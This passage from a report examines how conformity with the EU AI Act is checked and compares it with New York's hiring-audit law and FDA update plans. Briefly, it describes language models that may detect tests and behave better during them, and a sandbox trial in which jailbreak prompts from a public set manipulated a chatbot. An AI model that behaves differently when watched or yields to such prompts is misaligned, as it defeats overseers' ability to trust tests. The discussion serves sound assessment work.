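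| Material | Notified body (Annex VII) | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Training, validation and testing data | Where relevant and necessary | Where relevant and necessary |
| Logs | Not mentioned separately | On a reasoned request |
| Trained model and its parameters | Last resort | Not mentioned separately |
| Source code | Not mentioned separately | Last resort |

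An authority can obtain the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For many AI systems, the code wouldn't be very informative. The nursing tool's code might show how the program loads an application and prints a score, but the reasons for a low score are in the parameters, so national authorities seem to need the model more than the code.

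Authorities may also be able to get the trained model under the EU's general law on market surveillance, which lets them demand access to software embedded in a product when they need it to check compliance. An authority could argue that this software includes the trained model. The same law allows authorities to acquire samples under a false identity and take them apart. An official could therefore open an account as a small clinic, submit a few hundred invented applications to the nursing tool and compare the scores. The company wouldn't need to cooperate and couldn't prepare for the test.

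A system may also depend on a general-purpose model from another company that refuses to explain the model. If an authority can't finish its investigation for this reason, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must supply within 30 days any information the Office considers relevant.

Article 77 lets **fundamental-rights bodies**, such as a national equality body, obtain documents they need for their work. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

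This could help the nurses who trained abroad, for whom the company's own test was inconclusive. An equality body could read that result in the file and ask for a larger test, but Article 77 doesn't specify who would find or pay for the about 2,500 qualified applicants the test would need.

Before the amendment, these bodies could request the documents themselves. Now they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing documents without undue delay. Companies will have fewer officials to answer, but an equality body may have to wait if the authority is busy. The European Parliament and Council stress that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

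### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, Article 79 requires the authority to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days.

That is little time to correct a machine-learning system. In the earlier example, the nursing company needed about six weeks to retrain its tool, test it and release the new version. Under an order, it would have to contain the problem first, for example by disabling the tool or having recruiters review every affected rejection.

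If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified; otherwise, the Commission decides. For products in Section A of Annex I, the product law's own procedures apply instead, as long as they protect people equally well.

Under Article 82, an authority can require measures against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE marking, declaration or technical documentation. The authority sets a deadline for the provider to correct the fault, and if it persists, the authority must restrict, ban, recall or withdraw the system. It doesn't have to prove that the system ever made a mistake, so a provider can lose its market over missing documentation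 even if the system is excellent.

Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. But Article 85 gives the rejected nurse no right to have the tool tested.

### Inspections, commitments and fines

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority and some that the amendment spells out in more detail. Its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

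The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it and preserve relevant data. An order to preserve data could stop the company from overwriting an old version of a model.

A company under investigation can offer **commitments**, such as a promise to retest its system on more groups. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them or if the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Commitments can get a fault repaired faster than a long dispute would, but the case may close without a finding on whether the original test was adequate, and other providers would learn less from it. The AI Office must at least publish the main content of such decisions.

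To make a company cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company with a yearly turnover of €365 million takes in €1 million a day on average, so it could owe up to €50,000 for each day it refuses an inspection.

Providers also face fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or an authority that has asked for it. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. The AI Office can request information informally or by a formal decision. A company may decline to answer an informal request but may not mislead. After a formal decision, an incomplete answer is punishable too.

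A provider that breaks the requirements themselves can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The fine for hiding a known failure is smaller, but a provider caught doing so has committed both offences, which weakens any temptation to hide it.

### Who has to prove what

The Act has no single rule on the burden of proof. It changes from one stage to the next, and a presumption of conformity shifts it again:

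| Stage | Provider used its own method | Provider has a presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control | The provider must justify the method and the result | The provider must show that it followed the standard |
| Notified body | The provider must convince the notified body that the method is good enough | The notified body mainly checks that the provider followed the standard, but may ask for more tests |
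| Request under Article 21 | The provider must demonstrate conformity | The provider can point to the standard |
| Order under Article 79 | The authority must find that the system doesn't comply | The authority must also overcome the presumption |
| Measures under Article 82 | The authority must find a risk despite compliance | The same |
| Formal fault under Article 83 | The authority only has to find that, for example, a document is missing | The same |

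The difference is greatest when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is for the nurses who trained abroad. If an authority asks the company under Article 21 to demonstrate that the tool is accurate enough for this group, nine wrong rejections in 150 cases won't be enough to show it. But the authority can't use the same figures to prove that the rate of wrong rejections is too high if it wants to order a withdrawal on that ground.

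An authority could try to avoid this by arguing that a provider breaches Article 11 if its file fails to demonstrate that the system complies. That argument is strong against a provider that never tested the group, but weaker against one that reported the uncertainty and added human review until it had more data, as the nursing company did.

Suppose the company had followed a future harmonised standard that asked for only 150 cases per group. The same test result, with nine errors, would then probably be enough for the company, and the authority would have to find better evidence to challenge it. In borderline cases, the presumption of conformity may decide who has to pay for the next 2,350 test cases.

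Under general market surveillance law, authorities must also state the exact grounds for an order, and the company normally has a right to be heard first. An authority would do better to name the claim it rejects and the missing evidence than to say only that the file was unconvincing.

### Are there enough people to do the checking?

In the preamble to their amendment, the European Parliament and Council mention delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks, but give no figures for either.

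The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the activities each is designated for. Member states had to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025, and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes these reports to a board of national representatives, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them, so outsiders may find it hard to learn how many inspectors an authority has.

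The Act requires each authority to have enough staff at all times who, between them, understand AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks, standards and the law. A large country can spread this expertise across a department, but a small one may have to find it in a handful of people and compete with technology companies to hire them. In principle, authorities can get help from the EU testing facilities that the Commission must designate to support and advise them.

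Biometrics is likely to be the first bottleneck, because providers of biometric systems may all need certificates by December 2027 and the shortcut for existing notified bodies covers only Annex I products. A new body must apply, convince its national authority and wait for possible objections before it can begin its first assessment. The codes that define what it may assess have existed only since July 2026.

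The Act lets an authority allow a system onto its national market for a limited time before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. A queue at the notified bodies isn't one of the permitted reasons, so this exception won't solve a shortage of them.

### Should most providers assess themselves?

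The Act's preamble justifies internal control for most Annex III systems on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while hiring or credit-scoring systems pose different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first.

The argument for internal control has some merit. Someone who has spent a career testing lifts has no obvious advantage over the nursing company in judging whether a ranking is fair. If the law required a certificate from such a person, buyers might trust the tool more without good reason. Assessments would also cost small firms money and take up their time, and notified bodies have a commercial reason to keep their clients happy. Internal control at least makes it clear who is responsible.

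A nurse whom the tool wrongly rejects sees only a polite refusal, and she can't compare it with the refusals other people received. Faults of this kind can last for years without a complaint, which weakens the usual argument for self-assessment in product law, that people tend to notice dangerous goods, as when a toaster catches fire. An independent check before release would be most useful for these hidden faults, but Annex VI doesn't provide one. It also lacks the later audits that Jacobs and colleagues consider essential for systems that change or that nobody can fully explain.

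The second argument seems stronger in principle and the first in practice, at least until there are assessors who know how to test for discrimination. Until then, how well internal control works depends largely on the authorities. Because Article 21 doesn't require suspicion, an authority could pick systems at random from the EU database and ask for their files. If it checked one in twenty each year, a tool that stayed on the market for five years would have about a 23% chance of being checked at least once. A provider that expects an authority to read its file has a reason to write a good one. If authorities wait for complaints, providers of hiring tools will have much less reason to do so than makers of toasters.

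Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas without a new law, although Parliament and the member states can block the change. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. Random checks would provide evidence of how well internal control works, because an authority that reads only the files of companies that draw complaints can't tell how good the others are.

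## How well can an assessor judge a test method it did not choose?

An assessor can judge a test they have never seen before, because a few questions apply to almost any test. Answering them often takes only the provider's file, a conversation with the provider and a small sample of data. "Assessor" here means anyone who judges the evidence, whether a colleague of the developers, a notified body or an authority.

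### Questions to ask about any test

An assessor can check whether a test measures what the requirement is about by trying to imagine a system that scores well and still breaks the rule. If that is easy, the provider needs other evidence. Suppose the provider of the nursing tool offers as proof of accuracy that recruiters overturned only 1% of its rejections. The figure would be just as low if recruiters never opened the rejected applications.

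**Do the test data resemble actual use?** Suppose the maker of the casino's face-recognition system tests it on 500 excluded gamblers and 500 other people. It recognises 95% of the gamblers and wrongly matches 1% of the others, so 475 of its 480 alarms are correct. On a real evening, perhaps 20 of 5,000 visitors are excluded gamblers. At the same error rates, the system raises 19 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so most of the people staff stop are not excluded gamblers. A provider who advertised that "99% of alarms are correct" would mislead the casino, even though the figure is a true test result. If the casino is also darker than the test photographs, the error rates will change too.

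**Would a repeat test give the same result?** Systems built on language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the nursing company runs 2,000 qualified applicants through its tool twice. Each run wrongly rejects 80 people, but only 50 are rejected both times. The error rate is 4% in both runs, yet the outcome for 60 nurses depended on the run. The assessor should check how many individual decisions changed, as well as whether the total did.

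An assessor should check whether the provider set the thresholds before it saw the results, especially when a result falls just inside the limit, such as 6.1% against a limit of 6.2%. The date on a document proves little, since anyone can type an earlier one. A copy of the test plan that the provider sent to an outside laboratory is better evidence, and so is a log that nobody can change without detection. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for regulatory sandboxes that includes such a log. Anyone who holds a published check value can detect later changes to the entries. But no log can reveal a trial run that the provider made before it started logging.

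**Which conditions and groups did the provider leave out?** Buscemi and colleagues point out that a provider that influences the choice of tests can make its system look good through omission, without misreporting anything. Finland has two official languages, so the nursing tool could do very well on applications in Finnish and badly on untested ones in Swedish. The assessor can list the groups and conditions mentioned in the intended purpose and the risk file, and check for a test result for each. It should also ask which cases the provider removed. If the provider discarded 300 scanned applications because the tool couldn't read them, the results leave out 300 failures.

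**Could the system have been fitted to the test?** In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. Something similar can happen in AI without anyone cheating. If a public test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can score well because it has already seen them.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Developers have reported signs of this for some models in their own system cards, the documents they publish with new models. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. This is hardly a concern for a program that is given only photographs of moles, but it is a greater one for a general-purpose model that ranks job applicants, because ten CVs that differ only in the name are recognisable as a test.

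To reduce the risk that a model detects the test and behaves differently, an assessor can mix test cases into ordinary work and compare the results with logs from real use. The assessor can also check how artificial the test looks. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three AI models scored automated audits of other models, rating the realism of the test scenarios as well as the behaviour. A scenario that looks artificial is a reason to distrust a good result, but the model being tested may still detect a scenario that the judges find realistic.

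### Finding gaps in a file

It is one thing to have good questions and another to find the faults. Most of the trials so far concern reading documents.

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested whether language models can judge compliance from technical documentation. Hardly any real documentation is public, so they had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems, for uses such as exam supervision, hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the AI Act (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15). The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three people from a group of six lawyers, law graduates and law students read each excerpt and scored how probable compliance was, from 1 to 5. Ten language models scored the excerpts on the same scale.

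The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score for 113 of the 120 excerpts. Others were too generous. For example, o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less generous, but it then matched the experts less well in other respects. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

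The result is encouraging for a first reading of a file. An authority with 200 files and three inspectors could use a model to decide which to read first, preferably a model not known for lenient judgments. But an assessor compares many parts of a long file and can question the provider, while each model was given one excerpt and produced one answer. The answers counted as correct were also opinions about a law that no court has interpreted.

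A more basic limit is that none of the excerpts described a real system. A reader could notice that a provider had tested too few groups, but could not tell whether it had invented a test or used wrong labels. *AIReg-Bench* therefore measures how well a reader finds faults that are visible in the text.

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, examined an earlier step, working out what the Act requires of a particular system. Their tool, TERE4AI, generates requirements tailored to a project from its documentation. They tried it on two public software projects, one that ranks CVs and one that marks out body parts in medical scans. The tool produced 250 requirements, and five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37.

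For every requirement in the sample, at least three of the five experts gave high scores for correctness and completeness. An AI judge agreed with that majority all 37 times on both measures, but a judge that approved everything would have done just as well. The trial therefore provides little evidence of whether the experts or the AI judge would notice a bad requirement. The experts were not lawyers, and they rated how well each requirement matched the provisions it cited, not whether the tool had missed any.

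The trial is more informative about what documentation leaves out. TERE4AI looks for 44 facts that help decide how the Act classifies a system, and it found no value for 38 of them in one project and 39 in the other. Some may not have mattered, but the list of missing facts would give an assessor a good start on a letter to the provider. The classification was also uncertain, because although three experts agreed with the tool that the scan program was high-risk, one thought the Act banned it and another couldn't tell.

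The tool never reads code, and the experts didn't read any either, though 5 of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV tool named program files. A sixth expert, who rated only part of the sample, objected to having no way to know what those files contained. An assessor who reads only the documentation of a real system can't know what its program files contain either.

The automotive trial has a similar limit. Buscemi and colleagues applied their mapping of the Act's obligations to a program that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks, in a project with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. They filled in about 40 of their 66 checks with a sentence or two each. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with artificial attacks, but others are instructions or plans, such as an instruction to provide a datasheet for the training data or a plan to show drivers when the program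 is active.

This layout lets a reader separate what the team has done from what it still has to do. But the entries contain no detection rates, and the researchers don't conclude whether the program complies. An entry reporting a test with artificial attacks would read the same whether the program caught 99% of them or 40%. The requirements in Section 2 may not apply directly to this program, because vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, but that doesn't affect the work's value as an exercise.

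### Finding a bad system behind a good file

A system can be faulty even when its documentation is in order, so somebody has to test the system itself. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested a program that reads emotions from faces, part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the catalogue's six topics, reliability and fairness.

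The older documentation mainly reported the program's accuracy. A rebuilt copy chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time, but the researchers found that its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it assigned all four emotions equal probability. The accuracy figure alone would not have shown this low confidence.

The researchers treat the low confidence as a serious reliability problem. The training method may be partly responsible, because it didn't reward the model for giving realistic probabilities. Either way, nobody could have used the model's confidence to decide when to trust an answer.

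They then built a larger model and trained it on more varied photographs. These are the figures an outside assessor would see:

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 46% |

The new model passed because its accuracy was 68% and the minimum was 60%. An assessor with the questions above would still have several objections. If the confidence figure covers all answers, the model's confidence is now too high for its accuracy. The old and new accuracy figures come from different mixes of photographs, so part of the improvement may be due to easier pictures. The researchers also used another program to estimate people's age, sex and ethnicity from the photographs, and any errors in those estimates would distort the comparison between groups.

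The clearest problem is the result for older people, which is far below the minimum the model had to reach overall. The researchers found no more training photographs of this group and accepted the gap because older people are not the installation's main audience. They say the gap would have to close before the program could be certified for other uses. They deserve credit for publishing the figure, but it would not have been visible from the overall pass alone.

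Of the trials, this one best shows that tests can reveal what a file omits. But it covers only one system, and the assessors had built the model themselves. They also had a list of weaknesses from their own earlier attempt to certify the original program. An outsider with a polished file and a week to assess it might not think to check the confidence scores.

An outside tester found a weakness in a chatbot during a pilot by EUSAiR, an EU-supported project that held sandbox pilots from October 2025 to April 2026. The chatbot, made by an Italian start-up, helps companies write data protection impact assessments. Buscemi and colleagues, who took part in the pilot, report that the tester tried StrongReject, a public collection of prompts for checking whether a model can be manipulated into breaking its rules, and that a "non-trivial proportion" of the prompts succeeded. The start-up added safeguards,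 and the chatbot did better in a second run.

They give no percentages, so it is hard to judge how large the weakness was or how much remained. If the second run used the same prompts, some of the improvement may apply only to those prompts. A test on prompts the start-up had never seen would have been more convincing. Still, the assessment worked as intended, in that an outside tester found a fault and the developer reduced it before an official exit report came out.

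Other sandboxes have produced little evidence of this kind. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), a report by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and two partners, describes a trial with two medical device makers. Neither company had test data it could legally use, so no technical testing took place. The report sensibly recommends checking for suitable data before admitting a company. A sandbox's exit report can speed up a later conformity assessment, so assessors should check whether it is based on tests or only on legal discussions.

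Eleven systems had completed Spain's national sandbox by June 2026, which ended with a check of compliance with the Act. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports that diplomas were awarded but gives no result for any system. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guias de requisitos* calls the sandbox a "theoretical" test environment centred on training and advice, so the check may have involved little testing. The ministry could still help future assessors by publishing, without company names, the faults the check found and which of them it found only by looking beyond the documents.

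### Would another assessor reach the same conclusion?

If two assessors often disagree about the same evidence, a provider's result depends partly on who reads its file. Researchers have measured such disagreement in several related tasks. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with a background in AI research rated how reports on AI models cover social impacts.

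Several of the studies use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce:

| Study | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Pairs of volunteers, 390 ratings of reports | 85% identical; alpha 0.75 and 0.83 for two kinds of report |
| *Audit tools of the trade* | Three AI models, 640 audit runs | Alpha 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the behaviour |
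| Marino and colleagues | Three legal experts per excerpt, 120 excerpts | Alpha 0.65 |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Two assessors, 30 scores | 60% identical; 97% within one level |
| Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues | Five ethics experts, correctness of 37 requirements | Alpha −0.13 |

The experts mostly agreed, despite the negative alpha in the last row. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, and 91% of the pairs of experts agreed on whether a score was high or low. Alpha can fall below zero when scores are this similar, because the items have hardly any real differences for people to agree on.

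The tasks are too different for a ranking, but the details show where disagreement comes from. The legal experts disagreed most about Articles 10 (data) and 15 (accuracy), which also leave the most for the provider to decide. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two. Part of the disagreement came from individual scoring habits, since one expert tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.79. Training, or a few shared examples with agreed scores, might reduce such differences with little effort.

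The security assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but included nothing they could inspect. For example, a company may write that it scans its software for weaknesses without showing whether a failed scan stops a release. The two assessors settled unclear cases by giving the lower score. Authorities could adopt the same rule, which would give providers a reason to attach the scan results.

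Professional background also affects an assessor's judgment. In the EUSAiR pilot, technical, legal and domain experts interpreted the same test results differently. These differences are useful when the experts debate them within one team, but they are a problem if one notified body sends an engineer and another sends a lawyer, because the two bodies could then reach different conclusions from the same results.

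None of these studies compared notified bodies that had each examined the same working system. They also measured agreement, which is easier to reach than a correct answer. If five assessors all trusted the accuracy figure for the old emotion program, they would agree perfectly and all miss that its confidence scores are useless.

### Repeating tests, sharing them and testing the assessors

An assessor with access to the system and its data can repeat part of the test. Running the same cases again can reveal a wrong calculation or a different version of the software, but not mistakes in the labels. To find those, the assessor should ask someone independent to judge a random sample of the labels. If one label in 50 is wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The person has to know the subject, because if the original labels came from a recruiter who doesn't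 recognise foreign diplomas, a second recruiter who doesn't recognise them either will make the same mistakes.

Some new tests need no labels. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose one for programs that extract people's skills from interviews. The tester swaps words that suggest a person's gender and checks whether the program still finds the same skills. The researchers haven't yet reported results, but the idea is easy to adapt.

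An assessor could take 200 applications for nursing jobs, change only the country where the applicant trained, and count how many decisions change. Each change would need an explanation, and there may be a good one, for example if a nurse with that diploma first needs a licence to work in Finland. The test takes little work, but a tool that rejects good nurses from every country equally would pass it, so it can't replace a test of accuracy.

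Shared reference tests would help assessors who can't design their own. The toolkit of Buscemi and colleagues has a public catalogue of ten tools so far, including tools for detecting bias, measuring changes in data and checking resistance to manipulation. The toolkit stores results in a common format so that an authority can see whether a score is unusual. The project team has checked the tools itself but hasn't settled which authority, if any, should confirm that a tool provides evidence for a particular article of the Act.

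Once a test is public, developers can tune their systems to it, even without meaning to, so the organisers would have to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. A good score should add to the provider's own evidence rather than replace it, since no shared test suits every use.

**Proficiency testing** is the remedy that addresses the assessors themselves. It is common among laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories without telling them what the samples contain, then compares their answers. For AI, the organiser could prepare ten melanoma programs, plant a fault in five, and write an equally tidy file for each of the ten. Each notified body would assess all ten without knowing which were faulty. The results would show how many faulty systems each body approves and how many sound ones it rejects, which none of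 the trials above measured.

Such a test would be imprecise at first. A notified body that found four of the five faults might have a true success rate anywhere between 38% and 96%. Good planted faults are also expensive to make, and they stop being useful once participants tell each other about them. But notified bodies could share the cost, and some material already exists. Autischer and colleagues have published both versions of their emotion program, so an organiser could hand out the earlier version with only its accuracy figure and see who notices the problem with its confidence scores.

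Authorities that use language models to read files should test the models in the same way. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to score well with such a model. An organiser could give the model two files that state the same facts about a faulty system, one written plainly and the other polished to sound compliant. If the polished file gets a better score, the authority should not rely on the model to decide which providers to investigate.

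## How do other AI rules choose between fixed tests and open evidence?

Rules on AI differ in how much of a test they prescribe. The AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system decide most of the test, while New York City prescribes an exact calculation for hiring tools. The city's law has applied since July 2023, so it offers the best evidence so far of what happens when lawmakers choose the test.

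### New York's formula

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in the city from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes this calculation for each group:

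**impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios for the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women. The data must come from actual use of the tool, unless that use has produced too little data for a statistically significant audit.

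Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Many readers compare the ratio with 0.8, following the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 US federal hiring guidelines, but the law lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3. The employer might still lose a discrimination case under another law, and the published audit would help the person suing.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio takes no account of whether applicants are qualified. A tool that advanced half of all applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group but reject half of the good nurses. The tool in an earlier example, which picked 90% of the well-qualified men and women and nobody else, would score only 0.67 for women (36% ÷ 54%), so an employer who cared only about the ratio would prefer the lottery.

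The scoring rate can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the rates are equal and the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, the required figures won't show that disparity.

Missing data are a bigger problem in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they studied lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To see how much this matters, they assumed that everyone in the unknown category belonged to one group, and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates which that group could then have:

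**selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)**

In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 120, and their ratio would be 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 of 120 and the ratio 1.0. The reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either a clear disadvantage for women or none.

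On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers recognise that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% could have been below 0.8.

In small groups, a single selection can also change the ratio substantially. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids a misleading figure, but then nobody calculates whether the tool disadvantages these women.

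The formula doesn't include age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, avoids the term "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only against a narrow set of groups.

### What happened in New York

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have the final say and that it needs no audit.

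The researchers also suspected that employers withheld unfavourable audits, because a lawyer might consider a fine less risky than publishing evidence that could support a lawsuit. This inference fits the incentives, since the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day and an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to fear it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the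 same set.

Some of those 17 may turn out not to be violations, but the difference shows that even a prescribed calculation needs a trained reader. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects it to enforce more aggressively in general under a new commissioner with more money and staff.

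### Update plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, leaves the choice of test open but reviews it in advance. Under a **predetermined change control plan**, a manufacturer proposes future updates to its AI when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current non-binding guidance, recommends three parts:

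- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans, such as retraining the model to raise fewer false alarms.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance describes the same three parts in detail. The protocol should state the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each change. A table can link every planned change to the method for testing it. If a new version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The FDA doesn't prescribe a metric or a threshold, but it can ask for revisions to the plan or authorise the device without it.

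Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. A program that analyses skin lesions may move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the minimum in the plan, but a version for thermal cameras, or one for patients instead of doctors, needs a new application. A manufacturer that makes exactly the planned change to a ventilator program must also apply again if its test establishes the right answers by a different method from the one in the plan. The manufacturer may propose its own test, but after authorisation it can't replace that test with an easier one without a new application.

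The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the latest one. Suppose a program finds 95% of melanomas, and its plan allows an update to lose up to 2 percentage points in exchange for fewer false alarms. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version, three updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the program would find only 90.5%. Comparing each update with the original would reveal the decline.

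As an exception, the manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a computer broke down, for example, but an assessor should watch how the exception is used because it also gives a manufacturer under pressure a reason to look for such a cause.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The plan for the update required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and results for subgroups had to be no worse than before.

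Most devices still lack such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 with one among the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. It also finds that only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. The FDA may have seen more data than the summaries include, but doctors will often be unable to use them to compare two devices for a particular racial or ethnic group.

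The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. The three parts of the FDA's plan would be a sensible model.

### Evaluating general-purpose models in the EU

The EU has no conformity assessment for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must keep technical documentation and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

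Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't name a protocol, though its wording sounds stricter than Article 9's rules for high-risk systems. The requirements that tests be standardised and state of the art can also conflict, because experts need time to agree on a standard test, and models may have outgrown it by then.

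Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the **Code of Practice**, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the law doesn't require the Commission to disprove anything before it asks for more evidence.

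The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and asks for two main documents. In one of them, the **Safety and Security Framework**, the provider explains how it will identify, assess and reduce risks. It must also justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, include a safety margin, and state who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

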